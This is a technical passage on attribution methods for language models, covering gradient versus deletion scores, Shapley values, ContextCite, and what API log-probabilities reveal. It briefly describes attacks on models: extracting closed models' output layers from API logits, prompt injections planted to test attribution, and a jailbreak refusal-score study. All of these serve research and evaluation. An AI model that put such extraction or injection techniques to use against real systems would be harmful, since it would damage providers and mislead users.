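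Noiser is designed to measure the effect of a sizable disturbance, not to estimate gradients, so these results don't show that it estimates gradients well. The faithfulness test also favors Noiser, because the test masks random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score, and Noiser measures sensitivity to damaged embeddings.

### Activation patching, where the gradient is the substitute

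With write access to activations, the relationship between gradients and forward passes can reverse. Suppose a component has activation $a$ when the prompt mentions Barcelona and $a+\delta$ when it mentions Beijing. Activation patching puts the second activation into the first run and measures the change in an output score $M$. Attribution patching estimates this change from the gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the two quantities as

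$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The first is a one-sided finite difference along $\delta$ with a step of 1. The intervention of interest here is the full replacement, not the limit of a small step, so the forward-pass measurement is the reference that the gradient approximates.

Researchers accept the approximation because it takes less compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would take a separate forward pass, while attribution patching scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) also accepts an approximation to save compute when finding the important tokens in a model's written reasoning, replacing one forward pass per token with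 two backward passes in total.

How closely attribution patching matches the true effects varies widely. Zhang and Wang compared them on 14 combinations of model and task, looking at the five components with the largest true effects. As a share of the range of true effects, the average error ran from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task to 69% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found no significant correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the measured effects in the model π0.5 ($r = 0.089$). For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

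*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak relationship between estimated and actual effects for connections between components, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.531. The paper interprets the slope as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of two. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the numbers don't support that interpretation. A correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) and a slope of 0.53 imply that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread, so the slope is low mainly because the points are scattered rather than because of consistent doubling.

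Saturation again causes some of the errors. Attention weights come from a softmax, and Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key (the vector that determines how much attention a token receives) varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid. Where that curve is flat, the gradient misses the effect of a large change. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found components whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels their effect through later layers, so a small error in either can hide a large total effect.

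Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, and correct for it with the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps along the path cut the error from 20% to 4% on the task of identifying which of two people receives an object. The correction helped much less on factual recall, where the error for Pythia-410M fell from 69% to 64%. Integrated gradients also ended at 64%. Both methods should approach the true patching effect as the steps get finer, so their agreement at such a high error suggests that part of the gap on this task comes from something other than curvature.

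Exact measurements can also reduce the error in the gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. Their method patches a small sample of components, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in the sample, and uses the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the two-person task.

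Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by gradient and then patching those at the top of the list. In their tests on Pythia models, this found the most important components with less compute than the forward-only alternatives, which patched random subsets or blocks of components together. Patching the top of the list reveals components whose effects the gradient overestimates, but it misses important components that the gradient ranks too low to be patched. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching ranked one GPT-2 attention head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest. To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

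## Deleting words in place of computing gradients

Finite differences require small changes to the input, which a text-only interface doesn't allow. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from the usual definition of sensitivity, which is the change in the output divided by the size of a change in the token, as that size goes to zero. Without access to the embeddings, the smallest available change is to swap the token for its nearest neighbor in the vocabulary. For example, "lawyer" can become "attorney" or be deleted, but it can't change by a smaller amount.

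Black-box attribution measures how the output changes when a whole word, sentence or document is deleted or replaced. The gradient predicts this change only if the output changes at a nearly constant rate between the original and edited inputs, so it is unreliable under saturation.

### Leave-one-out

Suppose a model answers a question $Q$ with a response $R$ after reading a context $C$ made up of $d$ parts, which could be words, sentences or documents. Leave-one-out deletes one part, $s_i$, and measures how much less likely the same response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score as

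$$\tau_i = \log P(R \mid Q, C) - \log P(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Scoring all $d$ parts of the context takes $d+1$ forward passes, one with the full context and one for each deletion.

Leave-one-out holds the response fixed and needs its probability under each shortened context. An open model makes this probability easy to get, but a commercial interface may not return it, because the model can generate a different response when the context is shortened. Leave-one-out works best through such an interface when the response is a single token that stays likely enough for the interface to return its log-probability.

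Leave-one-out requires many passes through the model when the context is long. To reduce the number, Liu and colleagues first delete whole paragraphs, keep the paragraphs with the largest effects, and then delete single sentences from this shorter context. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping two paragraphs reduces the number of passes from 51 to 22. The shortcut assumes that deleting a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of its sentences' separate effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, the two correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. Combining this shortcut with smaller stand-in models and the reuse of earlier computation made attribution up to 300 times faster. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score at once with a provable guarantee,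 under an assumption of stability.

### Shapley values, LIME and ContextCite

Leave-one-out measures each part's effect only when everything else is present. Shapley values average over all the other possibilities. Write $D$ for the set of all parts and $f(S)$ for the model's score, such as the log-odds of the response, when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

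$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The exact calculation needs $2^d$ queries for $d$ parts, which is 1,024 for ten sentences and more than a million for twenty. Miglani and colleagues describe the usual estimate. The researcher shuffles the parts, adds them one at a time, records the change each one makes, and averages over many shuffles. For twenty sentences, 100 shuffles take 1,902 queries, because the empty and full contexts are the same in every shuffle and need only one query each.

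Exact Shapley values add up to $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$, a property called efficiency. Variants that require less computation can lose this property. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that a sliding-window version violates both efficiency and symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable parts get equal scores.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a particular input. Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts remain in the prompt. After querying the model on $n$ random deletions, LIME chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

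$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(v_k)\,\big(f(v_k) - b - w \cdot v_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weights are the attribution scores. The factor $\pi(v_k)$ gives more influence to prompts that resemble the original, and the $\lambda$ term, a LASSO penalty, pushes small weights to exactly zero. The user chooses $n$, and a different random sample can give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in the fit.

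Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of fit but sets $\pi$ so that the fitted weights approximate Shapley values. For a prompt with ten parts, a version that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much in the fit as a version that keeps five.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead weights all prompts equally. It keeps each part with probability one half, converts the probability $p$ of the original response to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a linear model with a LASSO penalty. If only $k$ of the $d$ parts affect the response, theory suggests that the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to $k \log d$. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a context of 98 sentences, for which leave-one-out would need 99. In the paper's tests, it also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few queries.

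The saving depends on sparsity, so ContextCite works less well on single words. A response may depend on many words, and words interact more strongly than sentences do. Users can check the fit by holding out a few random deletions and seeing whether the weights predict their effects.

Any method that scores one sentence of a response while holding the earlier ones fixed can also miss important parts of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth year from the context may barely change the second sentence's probability. Similarly, if a researcher holds reasoning text fixed while deleting parts of the prompt, an important part may seem to have no effect.

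### Redundant and joint evidence

The methods differ most when parts of the prompt interact. Suppose one prompt contains "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "See you at Tuesday's meeting", and either sentence is enough for the model to answer "Tuesday". Another prompt, adapted from an example in *TracLLM* (2025), contains "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", and the model needs both sentences to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Let the log-odds of the answer be 4 when the prompt contains enough evidence and 0 when it doesn't.

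| | Either sentence suffices | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds with one sentence | 4 | 0 |
| Log-odds with both sentences | 4 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Shapley value of each | (4 + 0)/2 = 2 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |

When either sentence suffices, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, although together they account for the whole answer. When both are needed, it gives each the full effect, so the scores add up to 8 instead of 4. Shapley values divide the effect equally in both cases, which avoids the misleading zeros but makes the two cases look the same. Computing leave-one-out scores as well distinguishes them.

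ContextCite also has trouble with more repetition. If any one of five sentences suffices, each has a Shapley value of 0.8. Without the penalty, a linear fit to random deletions would give each a weight of only 0.25, because a sentence makes a difference only when the other four are deleted, which happens one time in sixteen. The penalty shrinks these weights further. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail here.

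Such cases are likely in practice because a search tool often retrieves several documents that state the same fact. Agents can also duplicate each other's work. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a workflow with three roles. Their reference scores were 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) concludes that leave-one-out is reasonable on a small computing budget but less accurate and robust than Shapley values.

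A researcher who knows what to look for can handle redundancy with less computation by deleting related parts together. For example, an auditor who suspects that a user's nationality affects an answer can remove every mention of it at once. This won't reveal redundancy that the auditor hasn't thought of.

### What to put in place of the deleted words

Deleting words can also leave text that the model would rarely encounter. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and the model completes it with a list of his hobbies. Deleting "Palm" places Dave in a city called Coast, and the completion may change because of the odd name as well as the missing information.

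They recommend substituting something natural, such as another city. The score then depends on the substitute. If "Seattle, WA" replaces "Palm Coast, FL", the result measures the difference between those two places, not the importance of mentioning a place. Other researchers replace the deleted words with end-of-sequence tokens or with text that a second model predicts, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares methods of both kinds. Integrated gradients require a similar choice of baseline, so internal access doesn't remove the problem.

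Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural text becomes when tokens are deleted or replaced. They called a text out-of-distribution if it was less likely under the model than 99% of the original sentences. They altered the 10% to 50% of tokens in movie reviews that each of several attribution methods ranked highest. For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, deletion made 20% to 81% of the texts out-of-distribution, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the tokens with a marker for unknown words did so for at least 97% of texts. When other language models filled the gaps with fluent text, the rate was 1% to 11%.

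The filler also affected which attribution method looked best. For the instruction-tuned model, the three gap-filling models ranked the methods similarly, while the rankings from deletion and the markers correlated poorly with one another. A version of Gemma fine-tuned to classify the reviews was much less sensitive to the choice of filler, with at most about 2% of texts out-of-distribution for any filler. Results from fine-tuned classifiers may therefore make deletion look safer than it is for a general-purpose chat model.

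### Attribution from sampled text

Without log-probabilities, researchers have to estimate the effect of a deletion from generated answers. Suppose the original answer has a probability near 50% and researchers sample 400 answers from each version of the prompt. The estimated change then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so effects smaller than about 7 points are hard to distinguish from chance. Leave-one-out on 50 sentences would take 20,400 calls at this precision. For free-form answers, researchers also need a way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

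Rauba and colleagues' method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, compares whole collections of answers:

1. Sample several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one word with a near neighbor in an embedding space, and sample answers to the new prompt. Repeat for several neighbors.
3. Convert every answer to a vector with an embedding model, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
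4. Compare the two collections, compute a p-value, and average the results over the neighbors.

The comparison uses the energy distance. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are answers to the original and altered prompts, $\delta$ is the distance between two answers and a bar denotes an average over pairs, it is

$$2\,\overline{\delta(Y,Y')} - \overline{\delta(Y_1,Y_2)} - \overline{\delta(Y'_1,Y'_2)}$$

Suppose a model approves a loan 90% of the time with the original wording and 60% of the time after a swap. Let the distance be 1 between different decisions and 0 between identical ones. An answer to the original prompt differs from an answer to the altered prompt 42% of the time, but two answers to the original prompt also differ 18% of the time, and two answers to the altered prompt 48% of the time. The energy distance is $2(0.42) - 0.18 - 0.48 = 0.18$.

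The demonstrations don't establish how accurate the method is. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues take as a sign that the model is stable. It could also mean that the test had too few samples to detect an effect. The researchers show that results stabilize as the number of samples grows, but they don't compare the method with other attribution methods or with a known answer. A low score also depends on the replacement word. If "attorney" replaces "lawyer" and the answers stay the same, the person's occupation may still matter a great deal.

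Another approach is to have a language model judge the answers. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among the sources behind an AI search answer. The judge splits the displayed answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, and software computes Shapley values from those scores. This is more stable than judging a new answer for every combination of sources, because repeated judgments are unstable. However, it measures support rather than influence, since a source can support a statement that the model would have made anyway.

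Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a small network to stand in for the target model. The network assigns a number, called an energy, to a prompt and response. Training lowers the energy of pairs that the target actually produced and raises it for mismatched pairs, including fragments of prompts and responses, so that the network learns which sentences go together. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to select the prompt sentences $x_S$ that best account for a chosen response sentence $y_T$. Simplifying slightly, it minimizes

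$$E(x_S, y_T) - E(x \setminus x_S,\, y_T) + \lambda\,|S|$$

where $E$ is the energy and $\lambda$ discourages long selections. Training took 20,000 calls to the target model, after which the interpreter needs none. Their version of LIME used 1,000 calls per prompt, so the surrogate becomes cheaper after 20 prompts.

Rezaee and colleagues tested the selections on short biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. They prompted the model with only the selected sentences, then with only the remaining ones, and measured how strongly each new text implied the original response sentence. The difference between the two results is the faithfulness gap, where higher is better:

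| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using generated text | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

The surrogate came close to LIME. It beat the model's own explanations only for Llama, though Rezaee and colleagues don't limit their claim to that model. Other measures gave different rankings. When the researchers scored the log-likelihood of the original sentence instead, simple word matching reached 0.725 for both models, while the surrogate reached 0.124 for Llama and 0.204 for Gemma.

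The interpreter never tests the target model on the prompt in question, which is a limitation for auditors. It predicts influence from patterns in earlier prompts and responses, so it is unlikely to detect when the model uses an irrelevant detail in one unusual case. Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal. Leave-one-out does test the model directly, and for a single 15-sentence prompt, the 1,000 calls that LIME uses would be enough for 62 samples per version.

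### How deletion and gradient scores compare

On the biography task, Rezaee and colleagues also measured how often each method's top sentence was among the two with the highest leave-one-out scores. The rate was 25% for the gradient multiplied by the input, 49% for GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, and 76% for LIME with log-probabilities. With about 15 sentences per prompt, a random choice would succeed roughly 13% of the time. Gradients therefore predicted the results of deletion poorly, although LIME predicted them well.

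Deletion methods often do better than gradient methods in tests of faithfulness too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with the gradient norm, which scores each sentence by the size of the gradient at its tokens. With 32 queries, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the gradient norm on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini across three datasets. In Rezaee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-9B, the text-only surrogate did better than GradientSHAP, with a faithfulness gap of 0.228 compared with 0.160.

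Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results are less favorable to the more elaborate deletion methods. In their test, a second model rewrites the highest-ranked tokens to change the classifier's prediction, starting with 10% of the tokens and stopping at 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer changes. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked, averaged here over the three rewriting models:

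| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Erasing one token | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

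The gradient norm needed the fewest changes on the fine-tuned model, and one-token erasure needed only slightly more. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did no better than chance there, though the integrated gradients used only five steps from a zero baseline. On the instruction-tuned model, the gradient norm and erasure lost most of their advantage over random selection. On a third dataset, of news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for that model.

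Research on image models suggests one reason gradients can perform poorly. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) found that gradient-based attribution maps contain more high-frequency noise (abrupt changes from one pixel to the next) than black-box maps. They traced much of this noise to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The gradient flows back only to that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern.

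Filtering out the high frequencies narrowed the gap between gradient-based and black-box methods. On the image classifier ResNet50, the faithfulness of SmoothGrad rose from 0.23 to 0.37 and that of integrated gradients from 0.24 to 0.31. The best black-box method, RISE, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, compared with 48 seconds for the filtered SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues chose the filter's cutoff to maximize faithfulness, though on separate images. The improvement was smaller on a vision transformer, so the finding may not apply to language models, which don't use max-pooling.

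Transformers distort gradient scores in other ways. Layer normalization rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying the input by a constant leaves the output almost unchanged. The gradient multiplied by the input therefore adds up to nearly zero, however important the input is. Multiplying two signals makes the score too large instead. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$, the gradient multiplied by the input is $2x^2$, twice the output.

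*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) corrects these distortions by rescaling or blocking parts of the backward pass. On a vision transformer, this raised the average deletion-test score of FullGrad+, which adds up contributions from every layer, from 48.1 to 62.8. The plain gradient multiplied by the input improved only from 37.0 to 38.1. Language models contain similar components, so a poor result from a plain gradient there may reflect how researchers process the gradient more than the value of internal access.

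### The circularity objection

Most of these tests remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how much the output changes, which is almost what leave-one-out computes. If the test removes only the top-ranked part, no method can beat leave-one-out, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call an oracle for that measure. Their other measure checks how well the scores predict the effects of random deletions, which ContextCite learns to predict. Liu and colleagues use leave-one-out as the reference, so a poor result for the gradient norm in their tests means only that it disagrees with leave-one-out.

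Muzellec and colleagues suggest that black-box methods may do well because their objectives match the evaluation. When Rezaee and colleagues compare their surrogate with white-box methods, they avoid log-likelihood because it favors methods that use the same log-likelihoods, but their replacement measure still depends on removing sentences. A match between method and test doesn't guarantee a high score. Occlusion, which covers one image region at a time, scored only 0.20 on Muzellec and colleagues' faithfulness test, below integrated gradients.

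How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Deletion is by definition the right test of whether an answer would stay the same without a certain document. But it can't show that gradients are a poor measure of the model's sensitivity to small changes, because it doesn't measure that sensitivity.

Researchers can avoid the circularity by planting the cause of a response themselves, so that they know it before computing any scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted prompt injections, hidden instructions that override the user's request, into the context. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, for both handwritten attacks and those produced by an optimization algorithm.

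An injection is easy to find, though, because it is usually a single strong cause with no duplicates. A harder test would plant the same instruction in several documents. Leave-one-out should fail there, but the correct answer would still be known. Researchers can also train a model to follow a planted rule, then check both deletion and gradient methods against that rule.

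## What log-probabilities reveal about a model's internals

Deletion methods often measure an edit's effect as a change in log-probabilities. Log-probabilities also carry information about the activations that produce them, and they are the closest thing to an activation that an ordinary commercial interface returns. They can only partly replace a probe, because they depend on the model's final state at one position and not on how the model reached it.

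### The log-odds identity

As before, let $z$ be the model's final state after rescaling and $u_t$ the output vector of token $t$, so that the token's logit is $z \cdot u_t$. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_i \exp(z \cdot u_i)$$

The normalizer $C$ depends on every token in the vocabulary, so a researcher who sees only a few log-probabilities can't calculate it. But it is the same for all tokens, and subtracting one log-probability from another removes it:

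$$\log P(t) - \log P(s) = z \cdot (u_t - u_s)$$

The log-odds of two tokens therefore equal the dot product of $z$ and the difference between their output vectors. This makes the log-odds linear in $z$, unlike a single log-probability.

Suppose a model of width 2 uses the three-token vocabulary from earlier, with $u_{\text{Yes}} = (1,0)$, $u_{\text{No}} = (0,1)$ and $u_{\text{Maybe}} = (1,-2)$. If $z = (2,1)$, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, as before, and the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are $(2,1) \cdot (1,-1) = 1$.

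Now suppose an edit to the prompt moves $z$ to $(4,3)$. The logits become 4, 3 and −2, and the probability of "Maybe" falls from 0.09 to 0.002. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are still 1, because $z$ moved by $(2,2)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,-1)$. But the log-odds of "Yes" over "Maybe" rise from 2 to 6.

Chlenski and colleagues use the same geometry to break down leave-one-out scores. If $v$ is the difference between the two output vectors and $\Delta z$ is the change in $z$ when a sentence is deleted, the score is

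$$\Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

A score near zero can therefore mean that the deletion barely changed the final state, or that it changed the state a lot in a direction that doesn't affect these two answers. An API user sees only the product, so they can't tell which happened.

The rescaling before $z$ also lets a component change the log-odds without contributing directly for or against the answer. Suppose that the state before rescaling is $(1,-1)$ and that the model divides it by its root mean square, which is 1. With $v = (1,-1)$, the log-odds are 2. If a component adds $(0.75, 0.75)$, which is perpendicular to $v$, the root mean square rises to 1.25 and the log-odds fall to 1.6, making the answer less certain. Chlenski and colleagues found that this indirect effect was small in their deletion experiments.

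The identity holds for single tokens. Models often have separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and "YES", and a researcher may add up their probabilities before computing the log-odds. The logarithm of a sum isn't linear in $z$, so the result isn't an exact projection, though it stays close if one spelling has most of the probability.

### Directions and layers that stay hidden

A list of 20 log-probabilities gives 19 independent log-odds, each of which measures the final hidden state $z$ along one direction. In a model of width 4,096, $z$ could still change in at least 4,077 dimensions without affecting any of these log-odds. Researchers also don't know a closed model's output vectors, so they learn how far $z$ extends along each direction but not what the direction is.

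Log-probabilities reflect the combined effect of a model's layers, so they don't show what each component contributed. If attention adds 3 to a token's log-odds and an MLP subtracts 2, the total is the same as if attention had added 1 and the MLP nothing. Information that doesn't affect the next token may not show up at all. For example, a model about to write "The" may represent the user's nationality in a middle layer, where a probe could find it, without this changing the log-probabilities at that position.

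A researcher can bring information that a model represents internally into its output by adding a question to the prompt, such as "Is the user British?", and reading the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". Adding the question changes the activations, so the log-odds measure how the model would answer rather than what it represented before the question was added. Researchers still use these log-odds to compare closed models with open ones on the same questions, and they train classifiers on a model's answers to follow-up questions.

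### How full log-probabilities expose the final layer

Twenty log-probabilities reveal little about $z$, but a full set would reveal nearly everything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 logits, but it computes all of them from a vector $z$ with only a few thousand entries, so the logits can't vary independently. In the example above, the logit of "Maybe" always equals the logit of "Yes" minus twice the logit of "No".

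Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the output vectors, and $H$ the matrix whose columns are the final states for $n$ different prompts. The logits for all the prompts form the matrix

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where $h$ is the model's width. With more than $h$ prompts, the number of independent columns normally stops at exactly $h$, so anyone with enough full sets of logits can count the model's width. When Carlini and colleagues checked this on six open models, the estimate was within 1 of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

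At the time, some commercial interfaces returned enough information for this argument to work on closed models. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire output layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, confirming widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its output layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

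The recovered layers were correct only up to an unknown linear change of coordinates. This hardly matters for a linear probe, which can separate the same examples in any such coordinates. A researcher could therefore train a probe on a closed model's final layer without knowing its weights, using the log-odds of enough tokens against one fixed token. At width 4,096, this would take the log-probabilities of at least 4,097 suitable tokens, the same ones for every prompt. An interface that returns log-probabilities for only 20 tokens, which differ between prompts, does not provide enough data. Even full log-probabilities would not help with the middle layers, where researchers often place their probes.

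### When the interface returns only the top tokens

Top-K truncation leaves the log-odds between two answers exact if both are on the list. If only one is, the researcher can still bound them. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.98, the 20th and last token on the list has 0.00001, and "No" is missing. "No" can be at most as likely as the 20th token, so the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are at least $\ln(98{,}000)$, or about 11.5.

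Uncertainty about the whole distribution depends on the tail mass, the total probability of the tokens that the interface leaves out. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.95, the tail mass is 0.05, and any two distributions that fit the list differ by at most 5 percentage points in the probability they assign to any set of tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, prove this bound and show that it is normally exact for vocabularies as large as those of language models. In a small Qwen3 model trained on math problems, they measured the tail mass at 3,200 positions and found that it averaged 0.176 with 20 tokens listed.

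The uncertainty is much greater if an interface returns only relative scores, without the normalizer. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, and each unlisted token could be nearly as likely as the last one listed. If that last token had a ten-thousandth of the listed tokens' combined weight, the unlisted tokens could together have about 15 times the weight of the list. Nie and colleagues found that the uncertainty with relative scores averaged 0.908 with 20 tokens listed and was still 0.809 with 100.

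An average tail mass of 0.176 probably overstates the problem for a yes-or-no question, where a few tokens usually have nearly all the probability, but it understates the problem for a method that relies on unlikely tokens. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. At each step of the response, they subtract the average logit of refusal-related tokens from that of compliance-related tokens. With the full logits, the score agreed with refusal directions from the model's activations in 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack, so here output scores gave much of the information a probe would have given.

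Park and colleagues then simulated a top-20 interface on Llama-3.1-8B. Only 2% to 3% of the refusal-related tokens appeared in the top 20. The truncated score correlated with the full score at between −0.12 and −0.01, depending on the attack, and had the correct sign 52% to 58% of the time, little better than chance. With a list of 200 tokens, the correlation rose to 0.47 and 0.39 for two of the attacks but only to 0.04 for the third, which appends an optimized string to the request. The simulation covers one model and one score, but any method that averages over a long list of words would have the same problem.

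Truncation also affects measures of uncertainty such as entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, treat all tokens outside the top 20 as a single extra token. This makes the probabilities add up to 1 but slightly underestimates the entropy, because it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among those tokens.

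### Estimating probabilities from samples

When a researcher estimates a probability by counting sampled answers, the standard error as a fraction of the probability itself is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p = 0.01$, estimating that probability from $n = 1{,}000$ samples has a relative standard error of about 31%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 9,900 samples. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that the answer never appears, which makes the estimated log-odds negative infinity.

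Researchers can estimate the log-odds between two answers with fewer samples by raising the temperature, which makes rare answers more common. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, so they multiply the estimate by $T$ to recover the original value. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rarer one appears 9% of the time at a temperature of 2. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the log-odds falls from 0.32 to 0.22, even after doubling the estimate. This works less well when many other tokens are possible, because a higher temperature makes those more common too.

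A top-p cutoff can prevent sampling from ever revealing an unlikely answer. If one of two answers has a probability of 0.99, a cutoff of 0.98 excludes the other, however many samples are drawn. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports that GPT-5 models used to reject any top-p setting other than 0.98.

Sampling is more efficient when a researcher only needs to rank many prompts. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model derives from another by checking whether the suspect model gives higher probabilities to text that the original model saw later in training. The test depends only on the order of the probabilities. They gave OLMo-7B the first 16 tokens of each of three million passages from its training data and counted how often it produced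 the true next token. The rank correlation between these counts and the actual log-probabilities was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. One sample per passage was enough for the test to detect the relationship ($p = 0.00016$).

The correlation from single samples is presumably as high as 0.71, even though each estimate is either 0 or 1, because the true probabilities differ so much between passages. For any one prompt, an estimate from 16 samples is still imprecise, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the answer's true probability is one half.

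Answer frequencies sampled from a reasoning model correctly describe its behavior, but they aren't a projection of any activation. Suppose half of the model's reasoning texts lead to log-odds of 4 in favor of "Yes" and half to log-odds of 4 against. The researcher would count equal numbers of each answer and estimate log-odds of 0, although no run's final state had log-odds near 0.

### Noise in the returned values

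Identical requests often return slightly different log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how providers run their models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the other requests in the batch can slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. The temperature setting isn't the cause, because log-probabilities by definition refer to a temperature of 1. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average.

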